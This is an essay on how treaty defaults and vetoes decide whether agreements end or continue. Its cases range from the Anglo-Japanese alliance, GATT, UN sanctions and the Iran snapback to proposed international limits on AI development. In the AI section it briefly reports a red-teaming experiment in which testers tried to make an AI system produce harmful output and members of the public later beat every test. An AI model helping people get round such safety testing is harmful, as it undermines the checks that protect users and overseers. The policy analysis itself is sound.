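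Before the ruling, Britain would have had to renew the alliance publicly to keep it, which would have offended the Americans, who had warned against renewal. The ruling meant that the alliance would continue unless it was denounced, and denouncing it would have offended an ally that had fought on Britain's side in the First World War. For the moment, everyone in the discussions could accept doing nothing.

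The ruling was also convenient, which gives some reason to doubt it as law. According to Cassidy, the Lord Chancellor himself saw the question as more diplomatic than legal. Accounts of Curzon's position also conflict. Lloyd George told the House of Commons on July 11 that Curzon had shared Japan's view that neither side had given notice, according to a record in the National Library of New Zealand. The minutes show that Curzon had told the conference the opposite two weeks earlier. A press report in Papers Past's *Pacific Treaty* called the ruling a "bombshell" and noted criticism of the Foreign Office for leaving the conference uninformed.

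The alliance's default proved useful again that winter in Washington, where the United States, Britain, Japan and France negotiated a Four-Power Treaty that replaced the alliance's military commitments with a promise to consult. Under the treaty's fourth article, printed in the Directory and Chronicle (1922), the alliance would end only once all four countries had ratified the treaty. The US Senate had rejected the Treaty of Versailles two years before. Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, noted that if the senators also rejected this treaty, the alliance they disliked would continue.

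The Senate approved the treaty in March 1922, and the alliance ended on August 17, 1923 (Hansard, 1939), when the four countries exchanged ratifications. The continuation rule had kept the alliance in force for two more years, which gave Britain time to replace it with a treaty the Americans would accept. Japan received a much weaker promise under that treaty than it had under the alliance.

### American forces in the Philippines

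More recently, the Philippines let one military agreement with the United States end in 1991 and, in 2021, kept another that it had given notice to end.

The older agreement, from 1947, gave American forces the use of large bases, including Clark Air Base and the naval base at Subic Bay. A 1966 amendment shortened its term to 25 years. After September 16, 1991, either government could end it on a year's notice, so the agreement had a continuation rule. But the 1987 Philippine constitution overrode that rule by banning foreign bases after 1991 unless the Senate approved a new treaty by a two-thirds vote, and the Philippine government gave notice in May 1990. In practice, the bases had a lapse rule, and keeping them required the Senate's consent.

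President Corazon Aquino's government negotiated a new treaty that would have let the US Navy stay at Subic Bay for ten more years. On September 16, 1991, the Philippine Senate rejected it by 12 votes to 11. The treaty needed 16 votes in favor and fell five short, so eight opposing votes would have been enough to force the Americans out. Talks on a gradual withdrawal then failed, and the last American forces left Subic Bay in November 1992.

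The Visiting Forces Agreement, in force since 1999, sets the legal status of American troops visiting the Philippines for exercises and other purposes. It has no end date, but either government can terminate it on 180 days' notice. President Rodrigo Duterte's government gave notice on February 11, 2020, after the United States canceled the visa of a senator who had led the police during Duterte's violent campaign against drugs. The agreement would have ended that August, but in June the government suspended the termination for six months. It did so twice more, then withdrew the notice in July 2021.

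Duterte used the delay to bargain. In February 2021 he said publicly that the United States would have to pay if it wanted to keep the agreement, and he later described his decision to keep it as thanks for American donations of COVID-19 vaccines. The repeated suspensions worked much like the six-month extensions of the US–China science agreement.

| | Bases, 1991 | Visiting forces, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
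| What the agreement needed to survive | A new treaty with 16 votes in the Senate | No action at first, then suspension or withdrawal of the notice |
| Position of the president | Wanted the Americans to stay | Gave notice to end the agreement |
| Position of the Senate | Rejected the treaty | Asked the president to reconsider |
| American presence | Permanent bases, a symbol of colonial rule to many Filipinos | Temporary visits |
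| Security situation | The Cold War was ending | China was pressing its claims in the South China Sea |

The default probably helped the later agreement survive. Duterte could reverse his decision with a letter, whereas after the 1991 vote a supporter of the bases would have needed another treaty and five more senators. But the table lists several other differences that could explain the result. A volcanic eruption in June 1991 had also badly damaged Clark. The United States then decided to give up that base, so it had less reason to offer more money.

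The president and the Senate also disagreed in both cases, so the outcome depended heavily on which part of the Philippine government had the power to decide. Aquino would have let the Americans stay in 1991 if she alone had controlled the future of the bases. In 2020, the senators might well have kept the 1999 agreement if it had required a fresh Senate vote and the president had been willing to submit it.

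### How the largest members emptied the old GATT

Japan's notice ended the Washington treaty for everyone. In most large agreements, the terms stay in force for the remaining members when one leaves, but they can still lose most of their value.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), signed in 1947, had no expiry date, and its members usually adopted new rules by consensus. A country that liked the existing terms could therefore expect to keep them by refusing to consent to new ones. Richard Steinberg's 2002 article on consensus in trade talks (abridged in *International Law and International Relations*, Simmons and Steinberg, 2006) explains how the United States and the European Community got around such refusals.

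Developing countries had used the old terms to their advantage in the Tokyo Round of trade talks, which ended in 1979. That round produced new codes on subsidies and on dumping, the sale of exports at unfairly low prices. Under the GATT's most-favored-nation rule, a country had to give every member the best treatment it gave to any of them. Developing countries argued that this rule covered the codes, and that the GATT's staff could not administer the codes without a consensus. They won, so all members received the rights in the codes, but only those that signed had to meet the obligations. By 1990, only 13 of more than 75 developing countries had accepted the subsidies code, and only 15 had accepted the dumping code.

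American negotiators wanted to prevent a repeat in the next round, the Uruguay Round. The round covered services, investment rules and intellectual property, and most developing countries said they would not sign the agreements on these subjects. In the spring of 1990, the US trade representative's office settled on a plan that some officials privately called "the power play." The European Community agreed to support it that October, and the plan went into the draft final text in December 1991.

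The plan combined nearly all the new agreements in a single package, which every member of the new World Trade Organization had to accept. The package included an updated version of the GATT that was legally distinct from the 1947 version. After the United States and the European Community joined the WTO, they withdrew from the old GATT. This ended their duty to give most-favored-nation treatment to countries that stayed in the old GATT without joining the WTO.

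Suppose a country's rights under the old GATT are worth 10 a year, including 4 from access to American and European markets, and the new package would reduce that value to 7. If the old agreement continues unchanged, the country refuses the package and keeps its 10. Once the United States and the European Community have left, it gets 6 if it refuses and 7 if it joins. It therefore joins and ends up 3 worse off than before the talks. Each further departure makes the old agreement less valuable to the countries that remain, which gives them more reason to join the new one.

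The figure of 4 is roughly realistic. According to Steinberg, the United States and the European Community took about 40 percent of the world's merchandise imports in 1994. Any member could leave the GATT on 60 days' notice, but few others would have followed a government with a small market.

The threat was also easy to carry out, unlike most threats to withdraw. The United States and the European Community left the GATT together for a replacement that gave them the same benefits and more, and Steinberg finds that leaving cost them little money and did them little political harm. Their withdrawal left countries that refused the replacement worse off. Britain had done the opposite in 1921, keeping the old alliance in force until the new treaty was certain, which let it wait safely for ratification.

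Steinberg bases his account on interviews with American, European and GATT officials and on internal American memos. These sources are good evidence of what the negotiators intended, but weaker evidence that the withdrawal alone made developing countries join. Those countries also gained something from the package, including an end to textile quotas, though most of that change came late. Steinberg judges that most of them got little and gave up a lot. He adds that some of their negotiators came to think their countries were worse off than under the old terms.

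A continuation rule can keep an agreement's text in force, but the terms are worth having only while the members that give them value remain. Developing countries could still veto changes to the old GATT after such members left, but the veto no longer protected what they had wanted to keep.

Large members are not always free to do this. At the end of the Tokyo Round, some American negotiators wanted to threaten a similar move by proposing a separate agreement among industrialized countries. The State Department stopped them because it did not want to alienate developing countries during the Cold War. Steinberg expected the tactic to become harder as economic power spread, since more governments would have to leave together before the old agreement lost its value.

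## Can the veto over renewal be reversed or removed?

Japan could end the Washington treaty by sending one notice, but a country under UN sanctions can't end them that way. If the sanctions have no end date, they continue until the Security Council votes to lift them, and any of its five permanent members can block that vote.

### A veto can keep sanctions in force or end them

The legal scholar David Caron analyzed this problem in 1993 and called it the *reverse veto*, because the veto keeps a measure in force instead of preventing one. A Security Council decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, with no vote against from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Any of these five can therefore block the imposition of sanctions. If the sanctions have no end date, any of the five can also block lifting them, even if the other fourteen members now oppose them.

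The embargo on Iraq shows how long a veto can keep sanctions in place. The UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and set no end date. In its ceasefire resolution of April 1991, the Council promised to lift the ban on Iraqi exports once it agreed that Iraq had given up its prohibited weapons. Later in the decade, France, Russia and China pressed for relief, but the United States and Britain could block it. The Council allowed supervised oil sales to pay for food and medicine, but most of the embargo lasted until May 2003, two months after the American and British invasion. A condition for ending sanctions gives the target little protection if a state with a veto also judges whether the target has met it.

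A state can also demand something in return for its consent to lifting sanctions, as others do for their consent to renewal. In August 2003, Libya agreed to pay up to $10 million for each of the 270 people killed in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Britain then proposed that the Council lift its sanctions on Libya, which it had suspended in 1999. France threatened a veto because Libya had paid far less to the families of the 170 people killed in the 1989 bombing of a French airliner over Niger. Libya agreed in principle to pay those families more, France abstained, and the Council lifted the sanctions on September 12. The families' final settlement was $1 million per victim.

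But a reverse veto cannot make other countries enforce the sanctions. In June 1998, African governments decided that from September they would stop observing the flight ban on Libya unless the United States and Britain accepted a trial of the Lockerbie suspects in a neutral country. In August, the two governments proposed a trial in the Netherlands.

Caron suggested that the Council could include in the resolution creating a measure a different voting rule for ending it, such as a specified majority with no veto. The Council has more often used time limits. In 2000 it imposed a one-year arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which lapsed in 2001.

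A time limit restores the ordinary veto, so one permanent member can end the measure by blocking its renewal. The sanctions on North Korea allow a close comparison because they combine both defaults. The bans on trade and weapons have no end date, but the panel of experts that the Council created in 2009 to monitor compliance needed its mandate renewed every year.

On March 28, 2024, thirteen members voted to renew the panel's mandate, China abstained and Russia voted against. The panel stopped work at the end of April. It had been investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, so Russia had an obvious interest in ending the panel. Russia could not end the sanctions in the same way. It had asked for the sanctions to need yearly renewal too, which would have let it veto their continuation, but the other members did not agree. In October 2024, the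 United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up their own monitoring team, which can publish evidence but has no UN mandate.

Sanctions with an end date are just as vulnerable to a veto. In August 2023, Russia ended the UN sanctions on people accused of obstructing the peace process in Mali by vetoing their renewal, although thirteen members again voted in favor.

### How the Iran snapback reversed the question

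Negotiators deliberately built the reverse veto into the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in exchange for relief from sanctions. Western governments wanted a way to restore the UN sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but under the ordinary rule Russia or China could have vetoed that. The negotiators therefore arranged for the Council to vote on whether to continue the relief, rather than on whether to restore the sanctions. This procedure, known as the snapback, is part of Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously in July 2015.

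| Step | What the resolution provides | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Any state taking part in the deal can tell the Council that it believes another has significantly failed to meet its commitments | France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice about Iran on August 28 |
| Draft | If no member proposes a resolution to continue the relief within ten days, the Council's president must do so | South Korea, then president, proposed it |
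| Vote | The Council must vote within 30 days of the notice | The draft failed on September 19 |
| Default | If no such resolution passes, the old sanctions return after the 30 days | The 30 days ended on the evening of September 27, New York time |

On September 19, four members voted for the draft (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft needed nine votes to pass (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*), so it would have failed even if no country had a veto. Any seven members could have defeated it by abstaining. If it had received nine votes, France, Britain or the United States could still have blocked it alone.

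The Europeans also faced a second default, because Resolution 2231 and the power to restore the sanctions were both due to end on October 18, 2025. If nobody had given notice by mid-September, the relief would have become permanent before the 30 days were over. The lapse rule therefore favored Iran until the Europeans gave notice, after which the default favored them.

They tried to use that advantage to bargain. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, the British representative said Britain had offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. On September 9, during the 30 days, Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA that, according to Russia, covered all its nuclear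 facilities. The deadline may have helped produce that agreement. But France said Iran had still not resumed cooperation or accounted for 450 kilograms of enriched uranium, which it called a minimal demand.

Russia and China then proposed extending Resolution 2231 for six months, to April 18, 2026. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records that the vote on September 26 was the same as the first, with four in favor, nine against and two abstentions. Several opponents objected that the extension set no conditions for Iran. Sierra Leone, for example, wanted concrete steps with dates, such as restoring inspectors' access and lowering enrichment levels. Because the extension required a positive vote, its opponents only had to wait one more day to prevail.

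### A default works only for states that recognize it

Russia, China and Iran disputed that the sanctions had returned. Russia had argued before the first vote that there were no grounds for using the snapback and that the three European countries were themselves "chronic violators" of the deal. China blamed the crisis on the United States, which left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Britain replied that the resolution requires only that a participant give notice of what it believes to be significant non-performance. Britain had the stronger case on the text of the procedure, since a notice that needed everyone's agreement would have been useless against a state with allies on the Council.

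After the second vote, Russia's representative said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." In Russia's view, Resolution 2231 would expire on October 18 as planned. Iran's foreign minister called any attempt to restore the sanctions "null and void," and its ambassador had already said that Iran recognized no obligation to implement the result, according to the United Nations' *UN / IRAN SNAPBACK*. Britain held that the UN Charter obliged every member to comply.

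The snapback thus prevented Russia and China from using their vetoes but could not make them enforce the sanctions. The European Union restored its own sanctions on September 29, with real costs for Iran, but a ban on arms sales does much less if two of the world's largest arms exporters reject it. The restored UN sanctions have no end date and therefore carry a reverse veto, so Russia and China can ignore them but cannot formally lift them.

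An earlier attempt had far less effect. The United States had left the deal in 2018, but in August 2020 it gave notice under Resolution 2231, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members objected, and the Council's president took no action. The United States declared the sanctions restored in September, but almost no other government agreed, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in 2021. The procedure was the same in 2025, and the main difference was that more governments accepted that the states giving notice had the right to do so.

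The World Trade Organization applies a similar reversal to rulings in trade disputes. Under the old GATT, a panel's report took effect only if all members agreed, so the losing country could block it. Under the "reverse consensus" rule used since 1995, members adopt a report unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. This made adoption almost automatic, but the loser can still appeal, and a report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending. Appointing appeal judges requires ordinary consensus, so the United States could block new appointments, and since December 2019 the appeals court has been unable to hear cases. Because the court now has no judges, a losing country can leave a dispute unresolved by appealing. Reversing one decision rule therefore protects a measure only if no country can still veto an earlier step.

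### Why did the NPT become permanent?

In 1995, the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty used the treaty's own procedure to make it permanent. At the conference in New York that spring, extending the treaty indefinitely or for further fixed periods required 90 votes, a majority of the 178 parties.

Lawyers disagreed about what would happen if the conference made no decision. Some read the treaty as having a lapse rule, under which it would expire after its initial 25-year term unless the parties extended it. Others read it as having a continuation rule, under which it would stay in force until a conference made a decision, because the treaty offered only different ways of continuing. Countries that wanted concessions from the nuclear powers had more leverage under a lapse rule, since the nuclear powers badly wanted to keep others from building weapons. Nobody could be sure which reading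 would prevail, and even a small chance of losing the treaty gave both sides a reason to settle.

The nuclear powers and most of their allies wanted indefinite extension. More than 100 countries sponsored a Canadian draft proposing this, which was enough support to pass it. Indonesia and ten other countries proposed 25-year periods, each followed by another unless a majority of the parties decided otherwise. Mexico wanted indefinite extension tied to commitments on disarmament.

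The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, worked to avoid a vote. A treaty extended over the objections of dozens of members would have looked weaker, and the delegates could not agree whether the ballot should be secret. South Africa, which had recently dismantled its nuclear weapons, suggested a set of principles to accompany the extension. On May 11, the conference made the treaty permanent without a vote, as part of a package.

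The non-nuclear states obtained three main things in return. The first was a stronger review process, with a conference every five years and preparatory meetings beforehand. The second was a set of principles that included a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, early negotiations to end production of nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals. The third, obtained by Arab states, was a resolution sponsored by the United States, Britain and Russia that called for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Many Arab states were unhappy that Israel had nuclear weapons and remained outside the treaty.

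The nuclear powers have delivered only part of this. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. Negotiations on nuclear material for weapons have not begun. A conference on the Middle East zone, planned for 2012, did not take place, and disagreement over the zone helped prevent the 2015 review conference from agreeing on a final document.

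### Did the non-nuclear states give up their leverage too cheaply?

Critics of the 1995 decision to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely argue that non-nuclear states permanently gave up their leverage. If another renewal had been due in 2020, those states could have compared the nuclear powers' promises with their record and asked for more. Brazil had the same reason to prefer short renewals of the ban on digital tariffs.

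The loss is smaller than it appears if one counts only the concessions that states could win in return for their consent. Suppose that consent to each 25-year extension would have brought concessions worth 1. If states discount future gains by 5 percent a year, the concessions due in 2020 were worth about 0.3 in 1995, and an endless series of them, starting in 1995, was worth about 1.4. Permanent extension was then a bad deal only if it brought less than 1.4 times what a single 25-year term would have brought.

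A bigger difficulty was getting the nuclear powers to give something in return. They received permanent extension immediately and mostly made promises about later conduct, which had political weight but did not change the treaty's text. After 1995, a disappointed state could complain at a review conference, refuse to approve the final document or leave the treaty. Most non-nuclear states depend on the treaty to keep their neighbors from building nuclear weapons, so leaving would harm them more than it would harm the United States or Russia.

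That dependence also weakens the critics' case, because it would have made a threat to let the treaty lapse in 2020 hard to believe. Under Indonesia's proposal, the treaty would have continued in 2020 unless a majority voted to stop it, so lapse would not have been the default. And since Canada's draft already had enough sponsors to pass, the non-nuclear states that held out could not prevent extension. They could offer unanimity, which the nuclear powers valued, but probably not enough to accept a binding timetable for disarmament in return. The critics are right that the non-nuclear states lost a regular occasion to demand concessions, but they probably overstate how much those states would have gained from it.

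### How the EU removed a government's veto

The European Union went further in December 2025 and removed a veto that individual members held under its ordinary sanctions procedure. It had frozen the Russian central bank's assets in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and all 27 governments had to agree every six months to renew the freeze. Hungary threatened several times to refuse, and in January 2025 it agreed to renew the sanctions only after the European Commission, the EU's executive, gave assurances about energy security.

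Even a small risk of failure at each renewal accumulates into a large one. If each renewal had a 5 percent chance of failing, the freeze would have had about a 60 percent chance of surviving the ten renewals needed over five years.

By late 2025, the EU had two more reasons to worry about a lapse. It was debating a loan to Ukraine based on the assets, which would be risky if one government could release them. An American-backed peace plan would also have put some of the money into US-led projects in Ukraine and some into a joint American-Russian fund, according to Kreilinger's (2025) *Article 122 TFEU*, an analysis for the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies. Euronews (2025) puts the assets at €210 billion, including €185 billion at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium.

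On December 12, the EU's governments, meeting as the Council, adopted a new freeze under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. That article allows emergency measures "appropriate to the economic situation" and requires only a qualified majority, at least 15 of the 27 countries representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Hungary and Slovakia voted against it.

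| | Freeze under the sanctions rules | Freeze under Article 122 |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | It ends after six months | It continues |
| What keeps it in force | Agreement of all 27 governments | No vote needed |
| What ends it | One government's refusal to renew | A proposal from the Commission and a vote in the Council |
| Who can keep it in force by refusing to act | Nobody | The Commission, or enough governments to block a qualified majority |

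The older freeze still exists alongside the new one. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that if the sanctions containing the older freeze ended, the new one would keep the assets frozen without a vote every six months. Hungary and Slovakia kept their veto over the other sanctions on Russia.

### What would it take to lift the freeze?

*Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) contains no voting threshold for ending the freeze. Article 6 requires the Council of the European Union to amend the regulation on a proposal from the Commission. Kreilinger concludes that a qualified majority would be enough, which follows from Article 122, the regulation's legal basis.

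No single government therefore has a reverse veto, unlike a permanent member of the Security Council. Hungary and Slovakia together have less than 4 percent of the EU's population and could neither lift the freeze nor keep it in place. At least four countries with more than 35 percent of the population, such as Germany, France, Poland and Estonia, could together block an end to it. When each government lost its veto over renewal, the Commission gained one over ending the freeze, because the Council cannot lift the freeze without a Commission proposal.

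The regulation also sets three conditions for ending the freeze. Russia must stop its war against Ukraine, provide reparations large enough for Ukraine to rebuild without economic harm to the EU, and no longer pose a serious risk to the EU's economy. Article 6 provides that the measures "shall cease to apply" when Russia meets these conditions, so Russia has some basis for arguing that the freeze would then end automatically. But the same article leaves the Commission and the Council to make the change, so in practice they would judge whether Russia had complied. Iraq faced a similar problem under its ceasefire resolution.

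### Was the change legal?

The main objection is that the EU relabeled a foreign policy measure as an economic one to avoid a veto. In Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025), Til Leichsenring and Julia Popp argue that freezing a foreign state's assets is a typical sanction, and that the new ban is nearly identical to the old one. The EU had never adopted sanctions under Article 122. They point out that EU law separates foreign policy, where governments keep their vetoes, from the EU's other powers. The courts decide which rules apply based on a measure's main purpose.

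The Council responds that the freeze protects the European economy. According to the regulation's preamble, the median member country's growth in 2022–2023 was 1.9 percentage points a year below the pre-invasion forecast. Russia would probably spend the released money on the war and on sabotage, cyberattacks and other hostile acts in Europe, which would cause further losses. The preamble also describes the freeze as temporary, reversible and subject to regular review.

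This argument is economically plausible, but almost any important foreign policy measure affects the economy. If an indirect economic effect were enough, the Council could avoid unanimity whenever it wanted. The timing also counts against the Council, because the Commission proposed the freeze as part of its plan for a loan to Ukraine.

A reader of the article, Bruno Striebel, replied that the EU's top court has not yet interpreted the current version of the rule separating the two kinds of powers. He noted that the court has allowed measures with foreign policy aims under other parts of EU law. Leichsenring answered that he and Popp accept this, but that foreign policy cannot be the main aim. He added that five other regulations under Article 122 dealing with the war's effects had time limits, while this one has only a review. The court's view of the regulation's main purpose will probably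 decide the question, and the close match between the old and new freezes makes the Council's position difficult.

Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta accepted the freeze but reportedly added a statement that it should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy. Kreilinger warns that governments that lose a veto in this way may respond by vetoing other decisions that still require unanimity. A state that loses one veto still has leverage through the other decisions that need its consent.

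### What has happened since

The freeze has held, but EU governments have not agreed to lend Ukraine the frozen money. At a summit a week after the vote, they decided instead to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine through the EU budget. According to Politis' *Russia's Central Bank Files Second Challenge at EU Court Over Frozen Assets*, under a regulation of February 24, 2026, Ukraine has to repay the loan only once it receives reparations from Russia, and the EU reserves the right to use the frozen assets to service the debt in the meantime. If a court annulled the freeze, the EU could lose the assets as security for the loan.

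Russia's central bank has sued in several places. Fortune (2025) reported that the bank filed a case against Euroclear in Moscow on the day the EU adopted the freeze. The regulation forbids courts in the EU to enforce a resulting judgment, but Russian courts can enforce one against property in Russia. The EU's default, like the restored sanctions on Iran, has little effect in a country that rejects it.

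On February 27, 2026, the bank also asked the EU's General Court to annul the freeze, according to Interfax's *CBR challenges regulation blocking its assets in EU court* (2026). The bank argues that the regulation imposing the freeze violates its property rights, its immunity as a state institution and its right to go to court, and that the Council needed unanimity to adopt it. By late May, the bank had filed a second action, against the regulation on the loan (Interfax, 2026).

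In October, the court allowed twelve member countries, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief to support the Council in the case against the freeze, according to the Russian legal news report *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (РАПСИ, 2026). Russia's central bank had objected that so many parties would slow the case down. The twelve include Germany, France and Poland but not Belgium, where most of the assets are.

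In a separate dispute, the General Court in September 2026 dismissed Hungary's challenge to the use of income from the frozen assets for Ukraine, according to Euronews' *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge to Russian asset aid* (2026). The court found that the decision to spend this money on military equipment involved political and strategic choices in foreign policy, where EU courts have very limited powers, as a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) explains. The Council cannot easily use the same defense for the freeze because it adopted the freeze as an economic measure, so avoiding the veto exposed the freeze to fuller review by the courts.

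Governments still disagree about using Russia's frozen assets themselves. In August, four countries renewed the push to do so (Euronews, 2026, *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian assets to support Ukraine*). In November, the EU's ambassador to Ukraine said that adding the assets to talks on the 2028–2034 budget "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra, 2026, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*). The Commission proposed another loan of €45 billion instead.

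The Commission must complete its first review of the freeze by December 31, 2026. Even if it finds that the danger to the EU's economy has passed, the assets will stay frozen until it proposes releasing them and enough governments agree.

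## What do proposed AI agreements say about how they end?

The United States and China have started to discuss AI, but neither has agreed to limit its development. President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the two governments planned another round for November and agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). By mid-November they had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

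When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The detailed proposals for limiting AI development come from researchers, who disagree about how an agreement should end.

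### A ban that outlasts withdrawal

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a ban on developing AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They want the ban to last until such AI can be built safely, which they think could take decades. Their draft prohibits any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, used about four times that. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

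The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the danger of superintelligence, has a version of *Article XV*, the ending clause of a proposed AI treaty. The treaty has unlimited duration, but a party may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty uses the same test but requires three months' notice, while this treaty requires 12. During that year, the departing party must help the treaty's monitoring agency certify that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. The other parties can still take "Protective Actions" against it if credible evidence shows that it is working toward superintelligence.

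Under Article XV, a country that withdrew would give up its place in the treaty, but the remaining members could still enforce the central ban against it. Some investment treaties also bind governments after termination, but only for a set number of years.

The clause weakens a state's threat to leave by lowering what it would get outside the treaty. Suppose a state gets 4 a year by staying in the treaty and using its chips for permitted purposes. If it could leave with its chips and resume development, it would expect 7. Its threat to leave would be credible, and the other parties would have to offer concessions worth 3 to keep it. Under Article XV, it has to give up the chips if it leaves, so leaving is worth 0 and the others don't need to offer anything.

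The state might break the rule and keep its chips. Suppose its payoff would be −5 if the others stopped its project by force. A 50% chance of that would reduce the average value of leaving to 1, and any chance above 25% would keep the state in the treaty. The threat of force is more believable against a small country than against the United States or China, since an attack on data centers in either could start a nuclear war. A government set on racing could also skip the notice year, although that would reveal its intentions.

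### The missing end date

Article XV contains no date or test for lifting the ban. Under the general rule in Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, the parties could end the treaty only if they all consented. They could change the training limits without ending it, but if both founding members of the Executive Council had to agree, the United States and China would each have a reverse veto over any relaxation. Finke points out that an agreement without conditions for relaxing it may continue after the danger has passed. He adds that some people see the lack of consensus about an ending as a barrier to reaching any agreement.

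This objection is only partly fair to the MIRI researchers. According to Finke, they name several conditions for ending the halt, including a consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence are effective, strong safeguards against misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Article XV does not assign anyone to judge whether those conditions hold.

An open-ended ban may also collapse at a bad time. In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 sets out the case against a complete and permanent pause while describing a rival plan from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. On this argument, the pause would almost certainly fall apart within a few years or decades, the race would resume, and any secret project would have had longer to succeed. But in a discussion of the plan's release, a member of the AI Futures Project called the permanent pause a serious proposal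 that might even be better than the group's own plan.

### Five years, then another decision

Finke would have the agreement provide for a later decision about what comes next. His example is a cap on the computing power used to train AI, signed by China and the members of NATO. The cap would last five years while a new organization worked out conditions for raising it. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties accepted them, they could raise the cap in steps.

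He judges possible conditions by four criteria. The most important is accuracy, meaning how well a condition tracks the real danger. The others are how much freedom the condition leaves governments, how easily everyone can tell whether it holds, and whether earlier treaties have used something similar.

A fixed end date is clear and has many precedents, but Finke rates its accuracy as low because the danger may not have passed by then. Developers who expect the limits to lapse would also use the last years to prepare for a rapid expansion, as the state in the earlier example did when it built a factory for banned weapons. Tying the end to progress in safety research and in society's readiness for advanced AI would be more accurate, but nobody yet knows how best to measure that progress.

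One possible test is whether skilled people can make an AI system produce harmful output. Finke describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. After the company opened a challenge to the public, several people beat every test within five days. The American and Chinese governments may learn more about such tests from each other, since their talks are supposed to include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

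People would also have reasons to manipulate the conditions. Companies would try to meet them whether or not their systems were safe. If the parties required a period without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause one. If they required an international AI project that included a particular country, that country could keep the limits in force by refusing to join. This would give it a reverse veto that the negotiators might not have intended.

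Finke therefore leaves the choice of conditions until the parties have seen how the limits affect safety research. He wants the parties to approve the conditions so that the organization cannot impose ones that are too strict or too lax. With NATO's 32 members and China, however, unanimous approval would require 33 states to agree. He suggests that the agreement could instead name a smaller group whose approval is enough.

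### Why four months' notice?

Finke would let a state withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. In his example, a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train AI at the limit and starts building a data center for them. The members need time to respond before it catches up. The fastest such data center so far took about four months to build, so a 12-month notice period could leave members bound by the limits for eight months after the rival's data center was ready. If data centers become quicker to build, four months will also be too long.

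He would not include a withdrawal clause if no outside country could become a serious competitor. A member later surprised by such a competitor might invoke Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which in rare cases allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. But the parties must not have foreseen the change, and a government would struggle to argue that they hadn't if the negotiators had discussed that possibility.

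MIRI's proposal sets the notice period for withdrawal at a year so that the remaining parties have time to remove the leaver's chips. Finke's sets it at four months so that members can leave the agreement before an outsider overtakes them.

### What if the parties agree on nothing after five years?

If the parties cannot agree on conditions, Finke writes, they "may agree to extend the agreement by another 2 years, or terminate it." He does not explain what happens if they agree on neither. He begins his recommendation by saying the agreement should end after five years, which suggests a lapse rule. But the quoted sentence can also mean that termination, like an extension, requires a decision. In that case, the cap would stay in force until the parties made one.

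Suppose 32 members want a two-year extension and one refuses. Under a lapse rule, that country ends the cap for everyone. If the cap continues instead, that country has to either persuade the others to end it or withdraw alone. The lapse rule is the more natural reading, because the parties could end the agreement by unanimous consent at any time and would not need a special clause to do so. The same question arises again after seven years, since the proposal does not provide for a second extension.

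The NPT similarly did not say what would happen if its parties failed to decide on an extension, but they avoided the problem by agreeing in 1995. An AI agreement could include one sentence stating whether the cap ends or continues without a decision.

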